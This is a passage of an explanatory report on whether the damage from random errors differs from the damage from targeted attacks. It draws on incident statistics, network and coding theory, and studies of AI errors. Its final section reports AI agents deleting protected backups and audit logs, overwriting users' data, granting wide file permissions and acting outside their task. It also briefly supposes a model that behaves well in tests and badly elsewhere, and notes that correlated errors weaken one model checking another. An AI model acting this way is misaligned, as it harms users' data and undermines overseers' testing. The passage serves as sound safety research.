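Changes in reporting could explain why recorded attacks became more frequent and less damaging, so the figures don't establish that attackers' behaviour suddenly changed. CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a critique by Austria's computer emergency response team, points out that EU countries are adopting new reporting rules at different times. In Austria's data, voluntary reports involve malicious activity much more often than mandatory ones do. If other countries have begun to pass on more voluntary reports, the figures now include many small attacks that once went unrecorded, and these lower the average. CERT.at considers the published figures unfit for decision making, partly because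 a small country with low reporting thresholds could outweigh several larger ones.

### Data breaches

Breach records include many small events, so they are better for comparing a typical accident with a typical attack. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) analysed 2,253 breaches that became public in the United States between 2005 and September 2015. They called a breach malicious if someone targeted the information and negligent if it was exposed by accident. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, about eight times the 383 exposed by the median negligent breach.

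Accidents and attacks probably differ less in cost than in the number of records breached. Edwards and colleagues cite a model in which a breach of eight times as many records costs about five times as much.

Malicious breaches were only slightly more likely than negligent ones to be large. About 12% of them exposed at least 500,000 records, compared with 9% of negligent breaches. But negligent breaches were nearly twice as common, so they accounted for more of the large ones, 121 compared with 93. The largest breach was an attack in 2009, when criminals stole 130 million card numbers from the payment company Heartland.

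The negligent group also includes some thefts. Two thirds of its 1,412 breaches involved lost, discarded or stolen devices and papers. Somebody who steals a laptop to sell it has chosen the laptop but not the medical records on it, so the loss of the records is close to a random error. ENISA classifies cable theft as malicious in its telecom data, although a cable thief may care just as little about the service the cable carries.

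Errors have since become a smaller share of breaches in at least one large collection. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, miscellaneous errors make up 8% of breaches, down from 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in the 2024 edition. These percentages don't measure how much damage errors do, and the share can fall simply because attacks have become more common.

### Insurance claims

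Insurers record losses in money, which allows a more direct comparison than counts of records or user hours. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 claims for incidents between 2020 and 2024. At companies with less than $2 billion in annual revenue, criminal incidents cost an average of $265,000 and non-criminal ones $204,000. But the non-criminal figure includes several expensive legal disputes from 2022, over matters such as trademark infringement and wrongful data collection, which are neither attacks nor random errors. Staff mistakes are closer to what we mean by accidents. They cost an average of $94,000, so the average criminal incident cost 2.8 times as much.

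At larger companies, criminal incidents cost an average of $14.8 million and non-criminal ones $0.1 million. Only about 17 of the claims were non-criminal, so a single expensive accident could have changed the result substantially.

The largest criminal claim at a smaller company was $108 million, 21 times the largest non-criminal claim of $5.1 million. Part of that gap arises because 98% of the claims were criminal, and the largest of many claims tends to be bigger than the largest of a few. With the heavy-tailed losses described earlier, where a loss ten times as large is a hundred times rarer, 49 times as many claims would produce a maximum about seven times as large, even if accidents and attacks were equally damaging.

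Insurance data are therefore useful for judging the damage per event and, with that correction, the worst loss so far, but they are a poor guide to total damage. Companies buy cyber insurance largely because they fear crime, and many accidents probably cost too little to claim for or fall under another policy. Staff-mistake claims also fell from 235 in the previous edition to 88 in this one, even though the two five-year periods share four years. Either 2019 was exceptional or the way claims were collected or classified changed.

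### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Some of the largest losses of both kinds spread through software that many companies use. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* analyses about 38,000 paid insurance claims in the United States. The most expensive 2.5% of all claims exceeded $5 million each. Among claims involving malware or serious bugs in critical software, the top 2.5% exceeded $100 million each, and the real losses were larger because these figures reflect insurance limits. The study doesn't separate the malware claims from the bug claims.

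The NotPetya attack of June 2017 and the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 both began with a trusted update. Attackers hid NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through company networks, making disks unreadable. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty file that crashed Windows. NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance regulators, cites this incident as non-malicious but widespread in its consequences. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. No reliable worldwide count exists for NotPetya, but the shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The White House estimated that NotPetya cost about $10 billion worldwide. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost $5.4 billion, counting only the largest US companies, so the worldwide totals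 may not be far apart. Maersk's reinstallation took about ten days, while CrowdStrike had 97% of its Windows sensors running again after six days. NotPetya almost certainly did more damage per machine because it destroyed data, while technicians could usually repair a machine crashed by the CrowdStrike file by deleting that file.

### Why these figures don't settle the question

In the network experiments, the same network lost the same number of nodes, either at random or in a chosen order, so the choice of targets explained the difference in damage. Records of past incidents don't allow such a controlled comparison, because attacks and accidents affect different systems and enter the statistics in different ways.

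Many attackers aren't trying to do as much damage as they can. In a business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates somebody's mailbox, often to redirect a payment. According to NetDiligence, these incidents cost smaller companies an average of $98,000, about the same as a staff mistake. Ransomware cost an average of $631,000 because the criminals get paid by threatening damage, but even they need a victim who can still pay. An adversary who only wanted to cause harm could probably do more damage than these figures suggest.

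Defences also change which attacks succeed. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on a hospital's administrator account, where a break-in costs £1 million, and 100 on a reception computer, where it costs £10,000. Because the account is better protected, one attempt on it succeeds, compared with 50 on the computer. The hospital then records 51 successful attacks with an average loss of about £29,000. If the account had been as easy to break into as the computer, the average would have been £505,000. The attackers chose the same targets in both cases, but good protection made the average recorded loss about 17 times smaller. Deterrence can also keep damaging attacks out of the record, since a government that could shut down a rival's power grid may hold back for fear of retaliation.

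Accidents by trusted people and suppliers face fewer barriers. Engineers give a software update the access it needs when they install it, so a faulty one can reach places that an outsider would have to break into. In the telecom data for 2024, 13 incidents in which human error led to a faulty software change or update caused an average loss of about 26 million user hours each, more than twice the average for malicious incidents. The NotPetya attackers used the same kind of access on purpose. Malicious employees start with similar advantages, but NetDiligence has only 51 claims involving them at smaller companies. Those claims cost an average of $2.3 million, almost entirely because of 2022. In the other four years, the average ranged from $25,000 to $116,000.

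These biases skew the comparison in different directions. Strong defences and attackers who only want money make recorded attacks look less damaging than attacks could be. Leaving out small accidents makes the average accident look worse, and leaving out small attacks does the same for attacks, as ENISA's 2025 figures suggest. Without knowing how large each effect is, we can't correct the averages to estimate how much damage comes from choosing a target.

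Extreme events make even the uncorrected averages unreliable. Edwards and colleagues used their model to simulate ten years of breaches, holding their frequency and typical size constant. The total number of records exposed still rose by 282% in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. With only 15 or 16 malicious telecom incidents a year, chance could easily explain a reversal like the one between 2023 and 2024.

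The worst event so far is also a weak guide to how bad an accident or attack could be. In ENISA's database, 60 banking incidents accounted for 806 million of the 810 million user hours lost in the first quarter of 2026. Almost all the hours lost that quarter were attributed to system failures, and less than 0.1% to malicious actions. In 2022, however, attacks caused more lost hours than all accidents combined, so a reader's view of how much attacks matter would depend on which period they saw.

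## What lies between blind chance and a fully informed adversary?

Most real causes of damage are neither blind nor fully informed. The cable thieves in the telecom records chose cables for their resale value, and few attackers have a complete plan of the system they attack. Researchers in three fields have studied the cases in between, in networks that lose nodes, messages that lose bits, and groups of computers that have to agree. They fix the number of errors, vary what the source of the errors knows or can do, and work out how much more damage results.

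### A slight preference for hubs

Gallos, Cohen and colleagues (2005), in *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, made each node's chance of being removed next proportional to k^α, where k is its number of links. With α = 0, every node is equally likely to be removed, which is blind chance. With α = 1, a hub with 100 links is 100 times as likely to be removed as a node with one link, and with α = 2 it is 10,000 times as likely. As α grows, the process approaches an attack that removes the best-connected nodes first.

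They applied this to networks in which the number of nodes with k links falls in proportion to k^−2.5, so nodes with ten times as many links are about 300 times rarer. In theory, a very large network of this kind breaks up under random removal only when practically every node is gone. With α = 1, removing about 25% of the nodes is enough, and with all the hubs known, about 7% is enough. The mild preference therefore achieves four fifths of the reduction that a full attack achieves, even though each removal has only about a one in five chance of hitting the best-connected 1% of nodes. Once α is above 1.5 in these networks, a stronger preference gives the attacker no further advantage.

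An attacker can reach α = 1 without knowing where the hubs are. If the attacker picks a random link and follows it to one of its ends, the chance of arriving at any given node is proportional to its number of links. Someone who traces random cables and wrecks the machines they lead to is therefore far more dangerous than failures that strike machines at random.

Accidents can also hit hubs more often than other nodes. Gallos and colleagues mention that well-connected nodes carry heavy traffic, which can make them more likely to fail. The same traffic means that losing a hub does a lot of damage. These failures are still random errors, because nobody selects the hubs, but a run of them can look much like an attack.

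A negative α means that hubs are safer than other nodes. Gallos and colleagues suggest that the main routers in a university network might be out of service about a tenth as often as the machines at the edge, which corresponds roughly to α = −1/2. They treat α as the sum of two parts, for how fragile the nodes are and how much an attacker knows. If the routers' sturdiness contributes −1/2 and the attacker's knowledge contributes +1/2, α is 0 and the attack is no better than blind chance.

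### How little selection is enough?

A preference for hubs can also come from comparing a few candidates. In *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020) repeatedly looked at n random nodes and removed the one with the most links, which is best-of-n sampling applied to a network. With n = 1, the removals are random. In networks whose links are spread evenly, looking at about ten nodes at a time was nearly as effective as an attack with a complete map. Networks with large hubs require a somewhat larger n, because hubs are rare and a small sample usually misses them. The required n grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so it increases only modestly for a network a thousand times larger.

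Liu and colleagues imagine testers at a supermarket door who ask a small group of shoppers about their contacts, then vaccinate or quarantine the person with the most. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) describes another local method, asking random people to name a friend who has more contacts than they do and vaccinating that friend. On three real social networks and a model network, this worked almost as well as vaccinating the best-connected people first.

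An attacker can succeed with even less information, knowing only whether a node has more than one link and choosing at random among those that do. In *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009) studied networks in which, by the formula they use, about 75% of the nodes have a single link. This almost random attack needs to remove at most the other 25%, because nodes with only one link can't form a group larger than a pair. Limiting the choice to a quarter of the nodes takes two bits of selection.

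Real networks are finite, which narrows the gap somewhat. In simulations with 100,000 nodes, Magnien and colleagues had to cut 84% of the links at random to break up a network of this type, compared with a theoretical 100%. Removing the best-connected nodes first broke it after 1.7% of the nodes. But hubs take their links with them, and by Magnien and colleagues' formula this attack removes roughly 45% of the links, about half as many as random cutting. They conclude that the differences between failures and attacks "are not so huge". Whether that is right depends on whether an attacker's effort grows with the number of nodes removed or the number of links, as in the earlier discussion of removing hubs.

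### How much can a message carry through noise?

Coding theorists have worked out more exactly what an adversary gains from knowledge. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a line that flips some of the bits. She protects it with an error-correcting code, like the ones that protect a neural network's weights, and sends the resulting codeword. The simplest code sends every bit three times and lets Bob take a majority vote. Its rate is 1/3, meaning one message bit for every three bits sent. This code fails if two of a bit's three copies flip, and better codes avoid this by spreading each message bit over a long codeword.

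If the line flips each bit independently with probability p, the best rate at which Bob can reliably recover long messages is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain each flip is. It is 0 if bits never flip and 1 if they flip half the time. With p = 0.3, H is about 0.881, which leaves a rate of about 0.119. At that rate, 1,000 transmitted bits can carry about 119 bits of message.

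Now suppose an adversary chooses which 30% of the bits to flip. If the adversary sees the codeword, the achievable rate drops to zero. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, explain that even a very simple adversary can make the codeword hard to distinguish from another one.

James can pick a second codeword at random from Alice's code. Two unrelated codewords typically differ in about half their bits. Wherever they differ, James tosses a coin and on heads flips Alice's bit to match the second codeword. This changes about a quarter of the bits and leaves the string halfway between the two codewords, so Bob can't tell which of them Alice sent. Once p exceeds 1/4, no code with a positive rate lets Bob settle on a single message.

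When p is below 1/4, Alice can still send information, but at a lower rate than she could against chance. At p = 0.1, the best rate against chance is 0.53, while the standard guaranteed rate against a jammer who sees everything is 1 − H(2p), or 0.28. The best rate against that jammer is known only to lie between certain bounds, and *Tight List-Sizes for Oblivious AVCs under Constraints* (Zhang, Jaggi and Budkuley, 2020) describes finding it as perhaps the most central open question in coding theory.

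### A jammer who can't see

An oblivious adversary chooses which bits to flip without seeing the codeword. James can choose any pattern of flips, and he may know Alice's code and even her message. If Alice makes some random choices when she encodes the message, the best rate is still 1 − H(p), the same as for random errors.

Guruswami and Smith (2009), in *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors*, showed how to build codes that achieve this. Alice takes an ordinary code designed for random errors and shuffles the codeword's bits. James has to choose which bits to flip without knowing the shuffle, so when Bob undoes it, the flips are scattered as if by chance. Bob needs to know how Alice shuffled the bits, so she puts the instructions into small, heavily protected blocks at random places in the same transmission. Rahaman and colleagues used a similar idea to defend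 neural networks, scattering the weights among codewords, but their defence needed a secret key.

The shuffle matters because regular structure helps an attacker. In a linear code, a pattern of flips that confuses Bob about one codeword confuses him about every other, so James can choose an effective pattern without seeing the codeword.

### A jammer with a blurred view

A myopic adversary sees a noisy copy of the codeword. *Sufficiently Myopic Adversaries are Blind* (Dey, Jaggi and Langberg, 2016) considers an adversary who misreads a share q of the bits and can flip a share p. As the adversary's view gets clearer, the damage it can do jumps at q = p rather than growing steadily. When q is greater than p, the adversary can do no more damage than an oblivious one, but when q is less than p, it can do as much as one that sees everything.

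With p = 0.3, James can therefore stop Alice completely if he misreads 29% of the bits. A code that lets Bob recover the message with 30% of the bits wrong also lets James work out the whole codeword from his copy, which has only 29% wrong. If he misreads 31%, too many codewords still fit what he saw. There are about 4,000 when Alice sends 1,000 bits at close to the best rate, and nearly 10^36 when she sends 10,000. A pattern of flips that would confuse Bob about one of these codewords is useless against almost all the others.

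(In AI research, "myopic" usually describes a system that ignores the later consequences of its actions. The jammer's myopia is only poor eyesight. James reads the blurred copy to the end before choosing any flips, and can plan them all together.)

The jump doesn't occur in every setting. Dey and colleagues' proof that a view with q below p is as good as a perfect one covers only codes in which Alice makes no random choices. *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels* (Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues, 2018) studies signals of limited power instead of flipped bits. In that setting, a noisy view can help James more than no view, and over part of the range the damage he can do grows gradually as his view improves.

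### Seeing each bit in time

Timing also matters. In a simpler case, James, the jammer, erases bits instead of flipping them. Erasures do less harm because Bob can tell which bits are missing. If James erases 30% of the bits blindly, 1,000 transmitted bits can carry 700 bits of message. If he sees each bit as Alice sends it and then decides whether to erase it, they can carry only 400.

The number follows from the jammer's method. Suppose Alice's message is longer than 400 bits. James lets the first 400 transmitted bits through, and several messages still fit them. He picks a wrong one and then erases only the bits where its codeword differs from the right one. The two differ in about half of the remaining 600 bits, so 300 erasures are enough to leave Bob unable to choose between them.

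A jammer who sees each bit one step late loses this power. *Communication against restricted adversaries* (Sarwate, 2025) gives the rate in this case as 0.7, the same as for a blind jammer. To reach that rate, Alice must again make some random choices. Otherwise James can work out the message from the bits he has already seen and predict the rest, and the rate can't exceed 0.4. Seeing a little way ahead gives a jammer almost no advantage over seeing only up to the current bit, according to *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (2014).

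The table shows how much of a message 1,000 bits can carry when James may flip or erase 30% of them. The third row assumes that Alice makes no random choices.

| What James sees before acting | Message bits, if he flips | Message bits, if he erases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 119 | 700 |
| A copy with more than 30% of bits wrong or missing | 119 | 700 |
| A copy with less than 30% of bits wrong or missing | 0 | between 119 and 400 |
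| Each bit as Alice sends it | 0 | 400 |
| The whole codeword | 0 | between 119 and 400 |

### Does cleverness matter as much as sight?

For flipped bits, what James can see matters more than his computing power. The coin-tossing attack takes hardly any computing, because he chooses the second codeword in advance, then looks at one bit at a time and decides whether to flip it. Limiting his computing power therefore doesn't protect Alice when p is above 1/4, as long as he can see the bits.

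*Channel Capacity for Adversaries with Computationally Bounded Observations* (Ruzomberka, Wang and Love, 2022) examines the opposite restriction. James can extract any summary of the codeword that he can compute in a reasonable time, and can then take as long as he likes to choose which bits to flip. Even so, he does no better than a blind jammer if the summary is shorter than a share 1 − H(p) of the codeword. When p = 0.3, that limit is nearly 119 bits of summary for every 1,000 bits sent.

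Alice and Bob can also close the gap even when James sees every bit. If they share a secret shuffle, they can reach the random-error rate. They can reach it without a secret if Bob only has to produce a short list of messages that includes the right one. In the coin-tossing attack, for instance, Bob could list both candidates. Part of the difference between chance and an adversary therefore comes from requiring Bob to give a single answer.

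### Computers that stop and computers that contradict themselves

Some groups of computers must agree, for example on the order of payments, and their designers grade faults by what a faulty machine can do. In a crash fault, a machine stops. A group of 2f + 1 machines can lose f to crashes and still decide by majority, because the remaining f + 1 are more than half. In a Byzantine fault, a machine may do anything, including sending different answers to different machines. To withstand f Byzantine faults, a group needs at least 3f + 1 machines if they can't sign their messages.

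An example with three machines, A, B and C, shows why the larger number is necessary. C tells A to pay and tells B not to pay. B then tells A that C said not to pay. A can't tell whether C gave two different orders or B is misreporting C's order. A fourth machine can break the tie. Signatures can also help, because B could then pass on C's signed order and prove that C had contradicted itself.

Protection against the worst behaviour takes fairly few extra machines here. Surviving one fault takes four machines instead of three, and surviving ten takes 31 instead of 21. In the message problem, by contrast, an all-seeing jammer who can flip 30% of the bits reduces the rate to zero, and no amount of extra length restores it.

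A Byzantine fault can occur without any intent to deceive. A failing part may put out a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one machine reads as 0 and another as 1. The two machines then hold contradictory reports from the same source, as they would if it had lied to one of them. The category includes both a machine that sends random messages, which would seldom split a group, and one that chooses every message to split it. Designers who want a guarantee have to plan for the second kind.

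### What the comparison leaves out

Motive doesn't appear in any of these formulas. Liu and colleagues use the same equations for somebody vaccinating a population and somebody breaking up a network. Gallos and colleagues add an attacker's knowledge and a hub's own fragility into a single number. Coding theorists describe James as malicious, but this only means that they consider the worst pattern of errors he could choose given what he sees. Any process with the same information could produce that pattern, whatever its aim, so it makes sense to ask where AI systems fall on such a scale.

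But processes with the same view can do different amounts of damage. The results for messages give the most harm that could be done with a given amount of knowledge. The actual damage also depends on how closely a process's score follows the loss, as with the shiny apples, and coding theory leaves that out.

"Knowledge" also means different things in different fields. An oblivious jammer knows the entire code and lacks only the codeword, while a blind attacker on a network knows nothing about its layout. The jammer is more like an intruder who has the hospital's network plans but can't see what its computers are currently doing. Alice can make the jammer harmless by shuffling bits, with almost no overhead, but a grid operator can't shuffle substations, so an attacker with an old map keeps much of the advantage.

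Each theory also fixes the number of errors or faults in advance. A real attacker can often add strikes after seeing what the first ones did, and an accident can set off others. In *Codes for Adversaries*, Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2024) rank jammers by what each jammer sees, but they point out that this ranking doesn't capture every difference between random and worst-case noise. For instance, random noise in the standard model has no memory, so one flip doesn't affect the next. A blind process with memory can produce long bursts of errors, and Guruswami and Smith note that some codes that work very well against independent errors "fail miserably" against bursts.

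## Are the errors of a capable AI system random?

The errors of an AI system can be random in three senses. They can vary, so that a model makes a mistake on one run and not on the next. They can be independent, so that a copy of the model, or a different model, is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. And they can fall on harmless and harmful actions without favouring either. The third sense matters most for damage, because a random error is by definition one that occurs at a place and time unrelated to the harm it will do. Errors can be random in one sense but not in another, just as a die loaded to favour six still varies from roll to roll.

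### Do errors vary from run to run?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that AI systems may become more of a "hot mess" as they become more intelligent, instead of pursuing a single goal ever more consistently. To test this on language models, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and split their errors into two parts. Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average:

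error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes almost cancel out on average.

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly on 60% of runs, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 below a perfect model's, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The error is the sum of the two, 0.40, and the error-incoherence is the variance's share of that error, 0.24/0.40, or 0.6.

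This number always equals the accuracy. A model that is right a share p of the time has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), and the variance divided by the error is p. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.95, and its errors count as almost entirely random because it usually gets the question right.

Some of the measures in the paper behave in the same way. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues used squared error on whether each test of the code passed, so for a single test the error-incoherence is exactly the pass rate. The Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, also gives 0.6 in the yes/no example. But their main measure for multiple-choice questions is based on KL divergence, and it gives almost 1. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which pulls the average answer almost entirely towards the option the model picks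 more often. If that option is right, the bias nearly disappears. (They asked the most capable models to give a probability for each option instead of a single answer, which should soften this effect.)

For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the total error, so it can differ from the overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right on 100 yes/no questions. If it has a 60% chance on each question, its error-incoherence under squared error is 0.6. If it always gets the same 60 right, its error-incoherence is 0. Roughly, the measure shows how often a model succeeds on the questions that account for its errors.

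Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in summer 2025, so the models they tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, its choice between the two answers changed on almost every run.

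Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons longer or takes more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions and get fewer of them right, so the link with accuracy can't explain the rise. For the coding tests, where that link is exact, the finding means that as tasks get longer, a larger share of failures comes from tests the model sometimes passes, and a smaller share from tests it almost always fails. When the researchers compared runs on the same question, the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

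The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. In a toy task, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

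### What critics said about the "hot mess"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherent". The word usually describes someone whose actions don't fit together or serve any clear purpose, but the paper uses it only to describe how a model's errors split into two parts. By that definition, a model that almost never fails could count as highly incoherent if its few errors varied, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the results on model size tend to go against the paper's emphasis, and that the experiments can't support predictions about superhuman systems.

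Another critic on LessWrong argued that longer runs may end in more varied answers because of the questions themselves. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can make plausible. If so, comparing long and short runs would reveal little about the models. The experiments don't rule out this explanation.

Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications. They now use "error-incoherence" in the paper, and in their revised blog post they call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent". They still argue in the post that the results make accident-like failures somewhat more likely in future AI systems, compared with the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. One of the researchers defended the measure on the forum, arguing that if a model's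 errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time.

That argument is reasonable for the errors they measured, but it doesn't cover a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Such a model would make few errors in the tests, so there would be little error to split into bias and variance. A system can also be hard to predict and still have a consistent goal, like a burglar who chooses a different window each night.

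A model's answers can also vary while the damage stays the same. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, had small language models carry out maintenance tasks on the databases of a simulated shop. They repeated each task with different random seeds, which normally lead a model to produce different text. In 94–96% of cases, changing the seed did not change whether the run permanently lost protected data. Some of this agreement was inevitable because most runs caused no loss. About 10% of runs with the standard settings did, and if every run had carried that risk, two runs would have had the same outcome 82% of the time. The actual figure was higher because the losses were concentrated in particular tasks. These models' destructive errors were therefore far from random in this first sense, though the leading models are much larger and may behave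 differently.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

If a model makes the same error on every run, all its copies make it too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they always moved together. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591. If N answers all have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

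N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Thirty runs of one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers. Thirty different models would be worth about 1.65, and adding more could never raise this above 1.7.

Language models also share many of their errors on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

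Some of this agreement arises because a few wrong options are tempting to anyone, and because good models will all seem to make the same error when the answer key is mistaken. But in the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged only 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error across models by 5.3%. People's errors are also less correlated than models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

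Shared errors limit how much voting helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On questions they got wrong, models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Knight and Leveson's vote among three programs did much better, even though those programs also tended to fail together.

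Choosing models from different developers doesn't reliably make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. On one set of comparisons, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07, but the openly available models made more errors on that set.

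Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlation may help so little. They asked how often two models both accept the same false claim, using 15 models and five collections of claims. If each model accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a given false claim with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

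Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. In one of the experiments, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With these correlations, both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. Choosing the second model from a different family therefore helps a little in this example, but choosing one from the same family that accepts 15% of false claims would help just as much.

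The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. Under one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal signals, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. Under another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Reading internal signals instead of written answers reduced joint mistakes because it was more accurate, but the remaining errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

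Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, this test can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

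When one model checks another, a shared error is a common-cause failure, because the mistake and the failure to notice it have the same source. But most of these studies used questions with fixed answers, and an agent can go wrong in many more ways. For example, two agents that share a misunderstanding may damage different files.

### Do errors avoid the parts that matter?

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that language models' errors are spread more evenly over subjects than people's are. People who make mistakes in calculus will often admit they don't know the answer to a calculus question. Language models don't give this warning, and might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. The evidence on shared errors qualifies this, since mistakes that seem random to a person may recur on the same questions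 across models. Even if errors were spread evenly over subjects, they might not be spread evenly over harmless and harmful actions.

In the 1,000-component system described earlier, losing any of the ten weak components does 1,000 units of damage, and losing any other does 1. Suppose two AI agents each complete a task correctly on 80% of runs and disable one wrong component on the other 20%. The first agent's mistakes are spread evenly over all 1,000 components, so each does 10.99 units of damage on average. The second agent's mistakes are spread evenly over the 20 components relevant to its task, five of which are weak, so each does about 251 units on average, 23 times as much. But both agents have an error-incoherence of about 0.90 under the Brier score, because the measure doesn't account for which component a mistake disables.

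Neither agent chooses components for the damage their failure would cause, and the second may never make the same mistake twice. Narrowing 1,000 components to 20 takes 5.6 bits of selection, which can multiply the expected damage by up to 50. Competence alone can provide that much selection. Random keystrokes almost never delete a database, because they rarely form a valid command, but a capable agent's mistaken command is usually valid, refers to something that exists and runs with the permissions it needs. Agents also navigate a system by following references between files. More references lead to heavily used components, so agents probably reach those more often.

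Competence can also make errors safer, since an agent that recognises a payroll database may take more care with it. We have to measure whether competence makes an agent's errors more or less likely to hit a system's weak points.

In Kaya and colleagues' database tests, the agents' errors often affected data that matters in an emergency. In one task, agents were told that the disk was 95% full and asked to reduce whatever was taking the most room. They destroyed protected rows in the backup copy of the orders in 72 trials, and in the audit log, which records who did what, in 53. In another task, agents were asked to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. They followed the instruction literally, and on three of the nine database systems they destroyed protected backup data in more than 80% of trials.

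With the standard settings, 392 trials ended in a permanent loss, and 215 of those losses affected only the backup. The original orders survived in those cases, so nobody would have noticed any harm until something else destroyed the originals, and the hidden loss would have made that later accident much worse.

Whether an error was harmful also depended partly on the database system. On Cassandra, agents destroyed protected data in 62 of 432 trials, but Kaya and colleagues could undo every loss because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table. On MySQL, 66 of 432 trials ended in a permanent loss. They had removed MySQL's change log before each trial, however, and on a real server that log might have allowed some recovery. The share of trials with a permanent loss varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%, as it did between database systems.

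Coding agents can do harm through choices that seem reasonable. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects 150 cases in which agents caused unintended harm during ordinary tasks. About 51% involved deleting or wiping data, 58% affected something outside the scope of the task, and 23% loosened permissions (a case can fall into more than one group). One agent, asked to prevent access problems among teammates, gave every user full access to a set of files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents damaging files. Of these reports, 42% involved harm outside the project, 15% involved system files, 14% users' own files, and 13% secrets such as passwords.

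Both collections contain only cases selected or reported because they were harmful, so they can't show what share of all errors does harm. Controlled tests are better for this, though they usually include deliberate hazards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), testers placed users' changes and data where an agent was likely to overwrite them. The largest model, Sol, scored 0.83 out of 1 for avoiding this, and the smaller Luna scored 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.32. Sol, the more capable model, did better on both measures but still overwrote something in about one case in six.

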